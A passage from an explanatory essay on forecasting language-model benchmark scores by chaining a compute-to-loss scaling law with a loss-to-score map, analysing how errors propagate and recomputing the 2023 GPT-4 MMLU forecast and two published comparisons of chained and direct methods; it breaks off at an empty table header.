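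The 1% isn't fixed either. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that uncertainty in the exponent makes the loss forecast more uncertain in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the fitted runs. On logarithmic axes, the reducible loss (the loss minus its floor) follows a straight line, and any point on a fitted line is a weighted sum of the measured points. With five models, each using ten times the compute of the one before, the weights for a target with 100 times the compute of the largest are 1.0, 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6, from the largest model to the smallest. An error in the largest model's measurement therefore passes to the prediction in full. If all five measurements have independent errors of the same size, the prediction's error is 1.3 times that size, and almost twice that size for a target with 10,000 times the compute of the largest model. This calculation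 assumes that the floor is known, and estimating it adds uncertainty that is correlated with the errors in the other constants.

### What chaining adds

A direct forecast fits one curve from compute to score. If that curve describes the same models, its slope is g′f′, the same 4 points per doubling of compute, so a threefold error in compute also puts the direct forecast off by 6.3 points. Scatter in the loss affects both methods too. A model with an unusually low loss for its compute will tend to score above the direct curve, and this appears as scatter around the curve.

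The difference between the methods is therefore smaller than it looks in the table. If a forecaster fits straight lines to the same models in both methods, and loss follows compute closely, the two forecasts are almost identical. The second step amplifies errors from the first, as Krajewski and colleagues argue, but the steepness that amplifies them is also part of the direct curve. The chained forecast is worse only if chaining adds some error of its own.

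One such error comes from the second set of fitted constants. Krajewski and colleagues' direct power law has two constants, while their S-shaped score map has four and also needs a loss law. A curve with more constants can fit the existing models better but extrapolate worse, especially when there are few models.

The other arises because a laboratory usually fits its score map to measured losses and then applies it to a predicted loss. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* describes this procedure. If the loss law's predictions are all 0.02 nats too low, the map converts that into a forecast 4 points too high.

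### Generated regressors

Economists have long faced the same problem when they estimate a variable in one step and use it as an input to a regression in the next. They call such a variable a generated regressor. *Quantile regression with generated dependent variable and covariates* (2020) credits Murphy and Topel (1985) with pointing out that the usual standard errors are wrong if they ignore the first step. *Finite-Sample Properties of Model Specification Tests for Multivariate Dynamic Regression Models* (2026) explains that the mistake is to plug in the first estimate as though it were known. A forecaster makes the same mistake by entering 1.85 nats into a fitted score map and reporting an uncertainty of 6 points, when the uncertainty of the whole chain is 9.5 points.

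*Automatic Locally Robust GMM with Machine-Learning-Generated Regressors* (2023) separates two ways the first step affects the second. The first step changes the curve fitted in the second, and it changes the point at which that curve is read. When a laboratory fits that curve to measured losses, the loss law affects only the point at which it is read.

If an outsider calculates every model's loss from a published law, errors in that law affect both the fitted map from loss to capability and the loss forecast for a new model. These errors can cancel. If the law gives losses that are 0.02 nats too low for every model, the fitted map shifts by 0.02 nats as well, and the capability forecast doesn't change. But if the law takes only compute as its input, every calculated loss is just compute on a different scale. The chain is then equivalent to forecasting capability directly from compute, and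 the loss step adds no information about the models.

Errors in the losses of individual models do less harm than an error shared by all of them, because the individual errors partly average out in the second fit. *Nonparametric regression with nonparametrically generated covariates* (2012) shows that only a smoothed version of the first-step error reaches the fitted curve, so the first step can be fairly imprecise. It also finds that the error does more damage where the curve is steep. Averaging doesn't reduce the error in the loss at which the curve is read, because the target model has only one predicted loss.

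A forecaster can measure e₁ for any model with both a predicted and a measured loss. *Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables* (2020) makes a similar point about variables produced by machine learning, whose error researchers can measure and correct for using examples with known true values. For e₁, the models to check are the largest ones, which should be left out of the fit.

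### Steep and flat parts of the score map

The effect of a loss error depends on the predicted loss. The table uses the sigmoid for the invented four-choice test from the previous section, which has its midpoint at 1.9 nats.

| Predicted loss | Predicted score | Slope (points per nat) | Effect of a 0.02-nat error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 | 28.6% | 34 | 0.7 points |
| 2.0 | 45.2% | 147 | 2.9 points |
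| 1.9 | 62.5% | 188 | 3.8 points |
| 1.8 | 79.8% | 147 | 2.9 points |
| 1.6 | 96.4% | 34 | 0.7 points |

The same error moves a forecast about five times as much in the middle as near either end. An error of 0.05 nats would move it by 9 points at the midpoint but by only about 2 at 96%, roughly what the largest Llama 3 model scored on ARC-Challenge.

A sigmoid from 0 to 100% already has 77% of its maximum slope at 25.9%, the largest Delphi model's GSM8K score. Van Adrichem and colleagues used eleven stronger models from other developers to fit the score map, which determined its shape well. The forecast still failed when they fitted the loss law to only the smaller Delphi models.

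Near the floor, the low slope understates how much an error in the predicted loss can change the score. At a predicted loss of 2.2, the slope implies that an error of 0.2 nats would change the score by about 7 points. But if the actual loss is 2.0, the score is 45.2%, almost 17 points above the forecast, because the curve gets steeper between the two losses. The constant-slope rule works only for errors that are small compared with the width of the bend. For larger errors, the forecaster should use the whole curve to convert the high and low losses to scores, or simulate the chain.

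The effect of an error in the map's constants also depends on where the forecast sits on the curve. Misplacing the midpoint by 0.02 nats has the same effect as an error of 0.02 nats in the loss. An error in the ceiling hardly matters near the floor, but it shifts the forecast by half its size at the midpoint and by almost its full size near the top. For a forecast above 90%, an error in the ceiling may therefore matter much more than an error in the loss.

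### Uncertain losses and a curved map

Suppose the loss on this test is equally likely to be 2.0 or 2.2. The corresponding scores would be 45.2% and 28.6%, which average 36.9%. A forecaster who puts the average loss of 2.1 into the map gets 33.9%, which is 3 points below the true average. On the upper half of the curve, this method gives a forecast that is too high. At the midpoint there is no bias, because the curve bends in opposite directions on either side and the two effects cancel.

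For modest uncertainty, the bias is about ½ × g″ × σ², where g″ is the curvature of the map (the rate at which its slope changes) and σ is the uncertainty in the loss. In the round-number example, the compute and loss-law errors together make the loss uncertain by about 0.037 nats, which would produce a bias of only 0.4 points at a loss of 2.1. The bias grows with the square of the uncertainty, so it becomes noticeable mainly when the compute estimate is very rough. The loss law is also curved, but here this shifts the average loss by less than 0.003 nats.

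The bias affects only the average. If 2.1 is the median loss, then 33.9% is still the median score, because a lower loss always gives a higher score. A forecast of the median score therefore needs no correction.

### Noisy inputs make curves too flat

Random errors in the scores make a fitted slope uncertain, but they don't bias it. Random errors in the losses do, and they bias it towards zero. The models with the lowest recorded losses include some whose losses only look low because of measurement noise, and their scores are less impressive than such a loss would suggest. Statisticians call the effect regression dilution. For a straight line,

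fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + v)

where V is the variance of the true losses across models and v is the variance of the noise. If the true losses have a standard deviation of 0.05 nats and the noise has one of 0.02, the fitted slope is 86% of the true one, or 172 points per nat instead of 200. For a model whose loss is 0.1 nats below the average in the fit, the line predicts a gain of 17 points instead of 20.

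Noise of this size is plausible. When van Adrichem and colleagues measured ten Delphi models' losses on GSM8K solutions, their figures differed from Marin's by 0.84% on average and 2.09% at most. The two groups used different prompts and different subsets of problems. On a loss of 1.85 nats, 0.84% is 0.016 nats. Some of the difference may have been the same for every model, and that part would shift the score map rather than flatten it.

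Dilution biases a chained forecast because the loss law is fitted to many runs, so the loss it predicts lacks most of the noise in a single measurement. The flattened map then forecasts scores that are too low for models better than those in the fit. If the new input were as noisy as the old ones, the flatter line would be the better predictor. Averaging losses before fitting reduces the problem. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* uses a moving average over five checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If the checkpoints' noise were independent, this would cut it from 0.02 nats to 0.009 and restore the slope to 97% of its true value. Neighbouring checkpoints share some of their noise, so the real improvement is smaller.

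Dilution also affects direct forecasts when the compute figures are guesses, so an outsider can't avoid it by skipping the loss step. If the models in the fit are spread evenly over a thousandfold range of compute and each figure is typically off by a factor of three, the fitted slope falls by 23%, from 4 points per doubling to about 3.1.

### Errors with a common cause

When two errors are correlated, the combined variance has an extra term:

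σ² = a² + b² + 2ρab

Here a and b are the typical errors in points, and ρ is their correlation, from −1 to 1. The loss law's typical error is 3.7 points and the score map's is 6, so the combined error is 7.0 points if the two are independent, 8.5 if their correlation is 0.5, and 5.2 if it is −0.5.

Better training methods are a likely cause of errors that reinforce each other. Suppose a forecaster ignores two years of progress in these methods. The new model will have a lower loss than the old law predicts, and better post-training will probably give it a higher score at any given loss. Both errors make the forecast too low. Adding more models of the old kind to the data won't reveal the problem, because they all lack the new methods.

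Errors can also cancel for a systematic reason. Suppose a model's training data resemble the text used to measure loss, which lowers its measured loss by 0.03 nats without making it any better at the task. The loss law's prediction will then be 0.03 nats too high, and the score map, given the measured loss, will predict a score 6 points too high. Someone checking the steps separately would find an error in each, but the full chain would still predict the right score because it uses the predicted loss instead of the measured one.

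Something like this may explain why the chained forecast for BoolQ in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* was more accurate than either step on its own, but with a single model, chance is an equally good explanation. On ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, both errors lowered the forecast. An accurate final forecast is therefore weak evidence that the individual steps are accurate, and anyone reusing the chain should check each step.

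### Running the chain backwards

A forecaster may instead want to know how much compute a model needs to reach a given score. This calculation divides by the slope rather than multiplying by it. At 4 points per doubling, an 8-point error in the fitted relation becomes an error of 2 doublings, or a factor of 4 in compute. The last column gives the equivalent time, assuming the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year.

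| Points per doubling | Error in compute from an 8-point error | Error in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | Factor of 2 | 5 months |
| 4 | Factor of 4 | 10 months |
| 2 | Factor of 16 | 21 months |
| 1 | Factor of 256 | 3.4 years |

Steep curves therefore make it easier to predict the compute needed for a given score, even though they make the score hard to predict from compute. Estimates of the required compute are least reliable at the flat ends of the curve, where forecasts of the score look very accurate.

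Equal errors in the map from loss to score can also produce unequal errors in the compute forecast. On the invented test, the map predicts a score of 90% at a loss of 1.713 nats. If its predicted scores are 5 points too low, a loss of 1.761 is enough, and if they are 5 points too high, the model needs 1.636. If each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 0.02 nats, the required compute could be 5 times lower or 14 times higher than forecast. If faulty questions cap scores at 88%, no amount of compute will reach 90%.

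In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a similar chain to estimate when AI agents would solve 90% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Their chain goes from release date to Elo rating, which summarises how often people prefer a model's answers to another's, and then from Elo rating to score. They ran it backwards to get a date from the 90% score. They refitted the chain to 10,000 random resamples of the data and reported the whole range of dates. The median of such a range can differ from the date given by a single fit to all the data, so a forecaster should state which one a headline figure is.

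Barnett and Besiroglu's Direct Approach also works backward, from a required loss to the compute needed to reach it, so its answer depends heavily on the choice of constants.

### When a chain should do better

A chain has the advantage when one of its steps can use much more data than a direct curve could. Pimpale and colleagues give this as one reason for using two steps. They fitted the first step only to the best models of their time and the second to all available models, assuming that ratings and scores are related in the same way for both groups.

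Predicting accuracy from loss also makes it possible to use checkpoints saved during training. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* uses about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy from 16 small models, because every saved checkpoint has both. A direct curve can't easily use these checkpoints, since a half-finished run usually performs worse than a run planned to end at that point. However, 1,400 points from 16 runs are far from independent, and none of them shows how a much stronger model behaves. The researchers added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy to keep the curve sensible at high accuracy.

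Open models from developers who don't disclose their compute are a better source for the upper part of the curve. Anyone can run such a model and measure its loss and score, so it can be included in a score map, but not in a direct curve, which requires its compute. The extra models reduce the error in the fitted curve. They don't reduce the target's own scatter around that curve, which may grow if the developers used very different training data.

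An intermediate measure is worth using only if the forecaster can predict it well enough. Pimpale and colleagues fitted curves to earlier models and used them to predict the scores of later ones. The typical error was 8.0 points when they used a model's actual Elo rating and 10.2 when they used its training compute. If the errors are independent, predicting the rating can contribute up to √(10.2² − 8.0²) ≈ 6.3 points of error before the chain is no more accurate than forecasting from compute. The same calculation works for loss.

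A direct curve can take parameters and tokens separately, just as a loss law can, so a chain isn't needed to distinguish a small model trained for a long time from a large one trained briefly. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a direct curve that predicts the logarithm of accuracy from both quantities, with the same shape as the Chinchilla formula but no floor. Pimpale and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that would reach the same loss under Hoffmann and colleagues' law. Their direct forecasts from compute therefore rely on a loss law, but only to put the models on a common scale.

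If both steps would use the same few models, a direct fit is safer, since the chain adds constants without adding data. A better intermediate measure could change that by reducing the scatter around the score map. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging the loss over all tokens hides useful information, because two models can have the same average but differ on the tokens that matter for a task. Its method trains a neural network to predict future accuracy from the losses on individual tokens and the accuracy so far. This requires access to the model during training, so a laboratory can use it to decide whether to continue a run, but an outsider can't use it to forecast a run that hasn't begun.

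## A worked example: the February 2023 forecast of GPT-4

*GPT-4 Predictions*, by Stephen McAleese, forecast that GPT-4 would score 78.9% on the multiple-choice test MMLU. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, 7.5 points higher. McAleese showed nearly every number behind the forecast, so anyone can recompute the chain and look for the source of the error. He also revisited the forecast after OpenAI released the model, as Finnveden did with the earlier extrapolations from GPT-3.

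### From chips to a score

McAleese assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-4 on 2,000 to 15,000 A100 chips for one to six months, with each chip doing 1.6 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A short program in Squiggle, a language for calculating with uncertain quantities, turned these ranges into a median of 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with a 50% chance of a value between 3.2 and 9.7 × 10²⁴.

The next step needed a parameter count (N) and a token count (D). Sam Altman had said that GPT-4 wouldn't be much bigger than GPT-3, so McAleese gave it the same 175 billion parameters. For a model of that size, Hoffmann and colleagues recommend 3.7 trillion tokens in one place and 4.2 trillion in another, and McAleese used 4 trillion. These values give a training compute (6ND) of 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than the median estimate. The loss formula uses only N and D, so the forecast was for this smaller run.

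A check with 6ND would also have caught an error in the table McAleese used to choose the model's size. Its row for 175 billion parameters lists 6.67 trillion tokens and 3.22 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but 6ND gives 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that many parameters and tokens.

With the printed constants of the Chinchilla formula, the predicted loss is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.34 + 410.7/(4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.122 = 1.873

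For the score map, McAleese calculated the losses of five existing models with the same formula and drew a straight line through their MMLU scores. Recomputing the least-squares fit gives

score ≈ 459.3 − 203.1 × L

so the score rises by about 2 points for every 0.01 nats the loss falls.

| Model | Calculated loss | MMLU score | Score on the line | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 2.134 | 27.3% | 25.9% | +1.4 |
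| GPT-3 | 2.002 | 43.9% | 52.6% | −8.7 |
| Gopher | 1.993 | 60.0% | 54.4% | +5.6 |
| Chinchilla | 1.934 | 67.6% | 66.6% | +1.0 |
| PaLM (540 billion parameters) | 1.924 | 69.3% | 68.5% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4 (forecast) | 1.873 | | 78.9% | |

McAleese's *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* gives the forecast as 79.4%. Rounding may explain the difference, since a loss of exactly 1.87 gives 79.5%.

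The actual score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested the base model, before post-training, with five worked examples in the prompt, as in the tests of the earlier models. So the comparison is fair, and post-training can't explain why GPT-4 beat the forecast.

### Why the compute guess was low

Because OpenAI kept GPT-4's training compute secret, the retrospective uses an Epoch AI estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about four times McAleese's median. Epoch AI has since listed 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and labels the figure low-precision. The estimate is a fair check on the compute step because Epoch AI calculated it from hardware and training time, not benchmark scores.

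Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, give enough detail to split the error further. They estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP on about 20,000 A100s over 90 to 100 days. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, uses the same training time.

Squiggle treats a range such as "2,000 to 15,000" as a 90% interval that is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so its median is the square root of the product of its endpoints. The medians are about 5,500 chips and 73 days.

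| Factor | Median in the forecast | Later estimate | Later ÷ forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 chips | 5,500 | 20,000 | 3.7 |
| Running time | 73 days | 95 days | 1.3 |
| Useful speed per chip (FLOP per second) | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.8 |
| Total compute | 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.9 |

The number of chips accounts for almost the whole error. McAleese assumed that the chips would run at 51% of the A100's peak speed, which was slightly too high and just above Epoch AI's typical range. This partly offset the assumed running time, which was too short. The retrospective overcorrected the running time, inferring four to seven months from the dates when OpenAI finished GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

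Better information about the number of chips was available. One commenter called the chip range the crux of the forecast and noted that Microsoft had announced a 10,000-GPU supercomputer for OpenAI in 2020. Another cited a Morgan Stanley report that OpenAI was training its next model on 25,000 GPUs, most of which it had apparently also used for GPT-4, and suggested 17,500 as a midpoint. With 17,500 chips, McAleese's calculation gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

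The ranges were fairly reasonable. They imply a 90% interval for compute of about 1.4 × 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the later estimates fall right at its upper end. But McAleese passed only a single value to the next step. Carrying the whole interval through the formula and the line, with parameters and tokens in the same proportion as in the forecast, gives scores from 72% to 87%. A forecast of that range would have barely included the actual result.

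### Splitting the miss

To see how the compute error affected the score, we can keep the formula and the line and change only the compute. Increasing parameters and tokens by the same factor until 6ND reaches 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives about 400 billion parameters and 9.2 trillion tokens.

| Calculation | Compute | Loss | Score | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published forecast | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.873 | 78.9% | |
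| With McAleese's own median compute | 5.63 × 10²⁴ | 1.865 | 80.5% | +1.6 |
| With the later estimate of compute | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.833 | 87.1% | +6.6 |
| Actual result | | Unknown | 86.4% | −0.7 |

On this calculation, the compute estimate alone could account for the miss. Losing track of the estimate between steps added 1.6 points to the error, and the low estimate itself added 6.6. The loss law and the score map together were off by only 0.7 points in the other direction.

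The 0.7 is uncertain because it depends on the compute estimate. If 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is wrong by a factor of two, the corrected forecast could be as low as 84% or as high as 90%. The 0.7 is also a net figure, so it could be the result of two large errors that mostly cancel. For example, McAleese assumed no significant progress in training methods, and the retrospective suggests that this may explain why the forecast was low. But if GPT-4's methods were twice as efficient as those behind the Chinchilla formula, its effective compute was 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the line predicts 90%. Better methods can therefore help explain the low forecast only if something else in the chain made the forecast too high.

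The model's design adds to the uncertainty. According to a SemiAnalysis report summarised in The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), GPT-4 is a sparse model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Each token passes through two of 16 blocks, which have about 111 billion parameters each. Over the whole training run, that comes to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the parameters that every token uses would add more. This fits Patel and Nishball's total, but they also write for SemiAnalysis, so the two figures aren't independent.

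If the leak is right, McAleese's 4 trillion tokens were too few by a factor of about three. Reaching 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 13 trillion tokens takes about 276 billion active parameters. The formula and the line give 88% for that parameter count and 93% for all 1.8 trillion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to dense models, so even a forecaster who had known GPT-4's exact design would have had to choose which count to use.

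### Other reasonable choices

The conclusion that the compute guess explains the miss also depends on the straight line and the original Chinchilla constants. McAleese could have made other choices with the same five models, and one improvement to the constants came only later.

| Version of the chain | At 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | At 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line, five models (McAleese's) | 78.9% | 87.1% |
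| Straight line without GPT-J | 82.9% | 93.0% |
| S-shaped curve from 25% to 100% | 86.3% | 92.8% |
| Straight line, refitted constants | 73.0% | 79.4% |

A good reason to leave out GPT-J is that including it makes the line less steep in the range being forecast. GPT-J scores 27.3%, barely above chance, where the real relation is almost flat. According to the retrospective, GPT-3-style models improve only slowly on MMLU below 10 billion parameters.

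An S-shaped curve fits the flat part better. The version in the table rescales each score so that 25% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1, then fits a straight line to the log-odds of the result. With McAleese's loss of 1.873, it predicts 86.3%, within 0.1 points of GPT-4's score. Someone who had used this curve would probably have called the method a great success, even though the compute estimate was still several times too low. Correcting the compute would have raised the prediction to 92.8%, making the forecast worse.

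The refitted constants from Besiroglu and colleagues appeared in 2024, so McAleese couldn't have used them. Recalculating all five losses with them lowers the forecast to 73.0%. The later compute estimate raises it only to 79.4%, which leaves 7 points to be explained by the score map, better training methods or something else. The compute error looks like the full explanation under the original constants, but those are known to come from a faulty fit.

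### What five points can show

A prediction interval for the straight line shows how little the five models constrain the forecast. For a new model with loss L₀, the interval extends on either side of the line by

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (L₀ − L̄)²/S)

Here s is the typical scatter around the line, n is the number of models, L̄ is their average loss, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's loss and L̄. The multiplier t depends on n − 2, because the line has two fitted constants. With five models, t for a 95% interval is 3.18, compared with 1.96 for a very large sample.

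- Scatter (s): 6.07 points
- Distance of GPT-4's predicted loss from the average: 0.125 nats
- Sum of squared distances (S): 0.0281
- Half-width: 3.18 × 6.07 × √(1 + 0.2 + 0.55) ≈ 26 points

The forecast was therefore 79% plus or minus 26 points, or from 53% to 105%. The straight line has no upper limit, so the range includes impossible values above 100%.

Almost any result above the existing models' scores would have fallen inside this interval. Neither a score of 69%, matching PaLM's, nor a perfect score would have counted against the method. The interval also leaves out uncertainty about GPT-4's loss and about whether the relation is a straight line, so an interval that included both would be wider.

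GPT-3 and Gopher account for 97% of the line's squared error. Both trained on 300 billion tokens, and Gopher is 1.6 times as large as GPT-3. The formula puts their losses only 0.009 nats apart, so the line predicts a gap of less than 2 points between their scores, but the actual gap is 16 points.

McAleese calculated all five losses as if the models had followed Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe, but different companies had trained them on different text with different methods. Losses measured on the same text might have separated GPT-3 from Gopher more clearly. With calculated losses, any advantage from Gopher's training data appeared as unexplained scatter in the score map, and GPT-4's training data could have moved its score by a similar amount.

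Removing any one of the five models moves the published forecast only to between 77% and 83%, which may make the line look more reliable than it is. With so few models, the trend can stay about the same after each removal and the next model can still land far from it. GPT-4 landed within one percentage point of the line once the compute was corrected, which is mildly encouraging. But the interval allows 26 points, so one close result is little evidence that the next model will also land close.

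### How large was the miss?

In the retrospective, McAleese calculated the error as (86.4 − 79.4)/86.4, or 8.1%, and called the forecast fairly accurate. A commenter objected that the forecast implied GPT-4 would answer 20.6% of questions wrong, when it answered 13.6% wrong. By that measure, McAleese had predicted about 50% more mistakes than GPT-4 made.

Both calculations are correct. One divides the 7 points by the right answers, and the other divides them by the wrong answers. McAleese defended the 8% as following the standard definition of percentage error and added that students who score 91% and 99% on a test both get an A. Another commenter replied that a 99% chance of surviving a flight and a 99.99999% chance are almost equal in percentage terms but very different for passengers.

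The commenters have the better argument for scores near the top of a test, because percentage error on right answers makes almost any forecast look good there. Repeating the MMLU record at the time, 75.2% by a fine-tuned version of PaLM, would have given an error of only 13%. But as a model approaches 100%, a few faulty questions can double its share of wrong answers.

The error in points is easier to interpret than either percentage, if there is a baseline to compare it with. Predicting that GPT-4 would match the existing record would have missed by 11.2 points. The published forecast correctly predicted a new record, and its error was about a third smaller. PaLM had the best score of the five models in the fit, at 69.3%. GPT-4 scored 17.1 points higher, and the forecast predicted 9.6 of those points, or 56%.

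Comparing the forecast with older ones can also make it look better than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues report that 73 competitive forecasters in 2021 predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. McAleese came much closer to GPT-4's score, but Chinchilla had already passed 63.4% in 2022, and McAleese had that result to work from. A fair comparison would use forecasts made at the same time.

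### Inferring the loss from the score

In the retrospective, McAleese also judges the loss forecast fairly accurate, but had no usable measurement of GPT-4's loss. McAleese estimated it by fitting a line in the opposite direction, from MMLU score to loss, and entering GPT-4's score of 86.4%. This gave a loss of 1.85, close to the predicted 1.87.

That agreement can't test the loss law, because the loss was calculated from the score. On the reversed line, the inferred loss changes by only 0.0045 nats per point of score. A score of 70% would have implied a loss of 1.92, and a perfect score would have implied 1.79. Both are within 5% of the prediction, so the loss forecast would have looked accurate after almost any plausible result. The inferred loss also can't show whether the 7.5-point miss arose before or after the loss step, because the calculation assumes that the score map is right.

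The inferred loss also depends on which fitted line is used. Reading the original line backwards at 86.4% gives 1.836, while the separately fitted reverse line gives 1.85, because the original line minimises errors in the scores and the reverse line minimises errors in the losses. With parameters and tokens in the forecast's proportion, the Chinchilla formula gives about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a loss of 1.836 and about 1.0 × 10²⁵ for 1.85. McAleese then combined the inferred loss with the compute estimate to suggest 300 to 500 billion parameters for GPT-4, so that figure depends on the same assumption.

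The only loss OpenAI published for GPT-4 is on its internal code. McAleese read it from the chart as about 1.2 bits per word and converted it to 1.73 nats. Since a bit is 0.693 nats, the correct figure is 0.83. Even the corrected figure can't be compared with 1.873, which is for different text and a different tokenizer. A real test of the middle step would need GPT-4's loss on the same text as the other models' losses, and OpenAI has never released that loss.

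## Tests of chained forecasts against direct ones

McAleese's data allow a rough comparison of the two methods. A straight line fitted to the same five models' MMLU scores against the logarithm of their compute predicts about 75% at McAleese's estimate of GPT-4's compute, whereas the chain predicted 78.9%. With the later compute estimate, the direct line gives about 89% and the chain 87.1%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so the chain was closer both times, but by no more than 4 points in a forecast that was uncertain by 26 points. A useful comparison needs many models trained in the same way. Two research groups have made such a comparison and reached opposite conclusions.

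### A test that favours direct forecasts

Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. To compare the methods, they fitted curves to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. Their main direct curve has two constants, A and α:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of right answers, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that chance counts as zero. The curve is S-shaped. If ten times the compute halves −ln Q, successive tenfold increases raise Q from 6% to 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%. The tests also included a more flexible direct curve with six constants, which lets the trend bend. The chained forecasts predicted a loss from compute, then converted it to a score with either a straight line or a sigmoid.

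| Method | Error on larger models, relative | Error on larger models, points | Typical error on the fitted models, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct, two constants | 2.0% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Direct, with a bend | 2.7% | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Chained, straight line | 6.7% | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Chained, sigmoid | 6.4% | 4.7 | 1.7 |

The chained forecasts missed by two to three times as much as the direct ones. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors, but their comparison includes only the error of the final forecast, not the error in the predicted losses or the error the score map would have made with the measured losses. Without those two numbers, we can't tell whether the score map amplified a small error in loss or was the wrong curve.

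Choosing a curve by the last column of the table would lead to the wrong choice. Krajewski and colleagues say that the chained methods often fit the training data better than the direct ones but extrapolate worse. This is true of the example they plot, where the sigmoid chain fits ARC-Challenge better than the direct curve with a bend. On average, though, both chains fitted the smaller models worse than both direct curves did. One possible reason is that a direct fit minimises the error in the score itself, while a chain fits each step separately without minimising the error in the final score.

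The averages and spreads that Krajewski and colleagues report for the direct methods match their separate results for just five multiple-choice tests (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag), although they describe these averages, direct and chained, as covering all 12 benchmarks they tested. Over all 12, the direct errors were 4.7% and 5.0%, and on GSM8K the two-constant curve missed by 5.6 points. The chained averages therefore probably cover only the five easier tests too. For the straight-line chain, the standard deviation across tests (7.0%) is larger than the average error, so one or two tests probably account for most of that error.

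Krajewski and colleagues also varied the compute cut-off between fitted and held-out runs, starting as low as 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The direct forecasts stayed accurate over a wide range of cut-offs, but the chained forecasts kept their error below 10% only when the fit included much larger runs.

### A test that favours the chain

A year earlier, Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained small models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, making 16 models. From these they predicted the scores of two larger OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Together, the small models used about 1% of the compute of the two large ones.

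The chained forecast first predicted the loss on each test's correct answers, then used that loss to predict the score. Over eight multiple-choice tests, its average error was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the 13-billion-parameter one. A single formula that merged the two steps, predicting the score directly from parameters and tokens, had an average error of more than 30 points.

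That average is weak evidence about direct forecasting in general. The merged formula did worse than the chain on only four of the eight tests. On the other four, the chain's errors for the 7-billion-parameter model add up to 15 points, so the merged formula's add up to at most 15. For the merged formula's average over all eight tests to exceed 30 points, its errors on the four bad tests must have averaged more than 55. An error that large means the fit failed. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted curve didn't change with model size at all.

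The breakdown isn't surprising, since the formula has seven constants and the researchers fitted it to 16 finished models. The chain could also use the checkpoints saved during training, which is an advantage but doesn't show that a simpler direct curve would have failed.

### Where the chain's errors came from

Unlike Krajewski and colleagues, Bhagia and colleagues measured the error of each step separately. These are the relative errors for the 7-billion-parameter model, including those on two noisy tests that they left out of their main set of eight.

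| Test | Predicted loss | Score from the measured loss | Score from the predicted loss (full chain) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| Winogrande | 4.5% | 23.7% | 8.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
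| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |

The first column gives error as a percentage of a loss and the others give it as a percentage of a score, so comparing the first column with the others means little. The chain's error is larger than either step's error on ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and HellaSwag, which looks like compounding, but it is smaller than both on BoolQ, Social IQa and PIQA.

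The last two columns both give errors in the score, from forecasts that differ only in which loss went into the map. The difference between the two forecasts is therefore the effect of the loss error, in points. The errors were published without signs, but the researchers also published the fitted curves, which show how far each loss error should have moved the score. On Social IQa, for example, the predicted loss was 4.3% too high. According to the curve, this should have lowered the forecast score by about 4 points, which fits the published errors only if the map's own error made the score 2.8 points too high.

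| Test | Effect of the loss error (points) | Score map's own error (points) | Directions | Chain's error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
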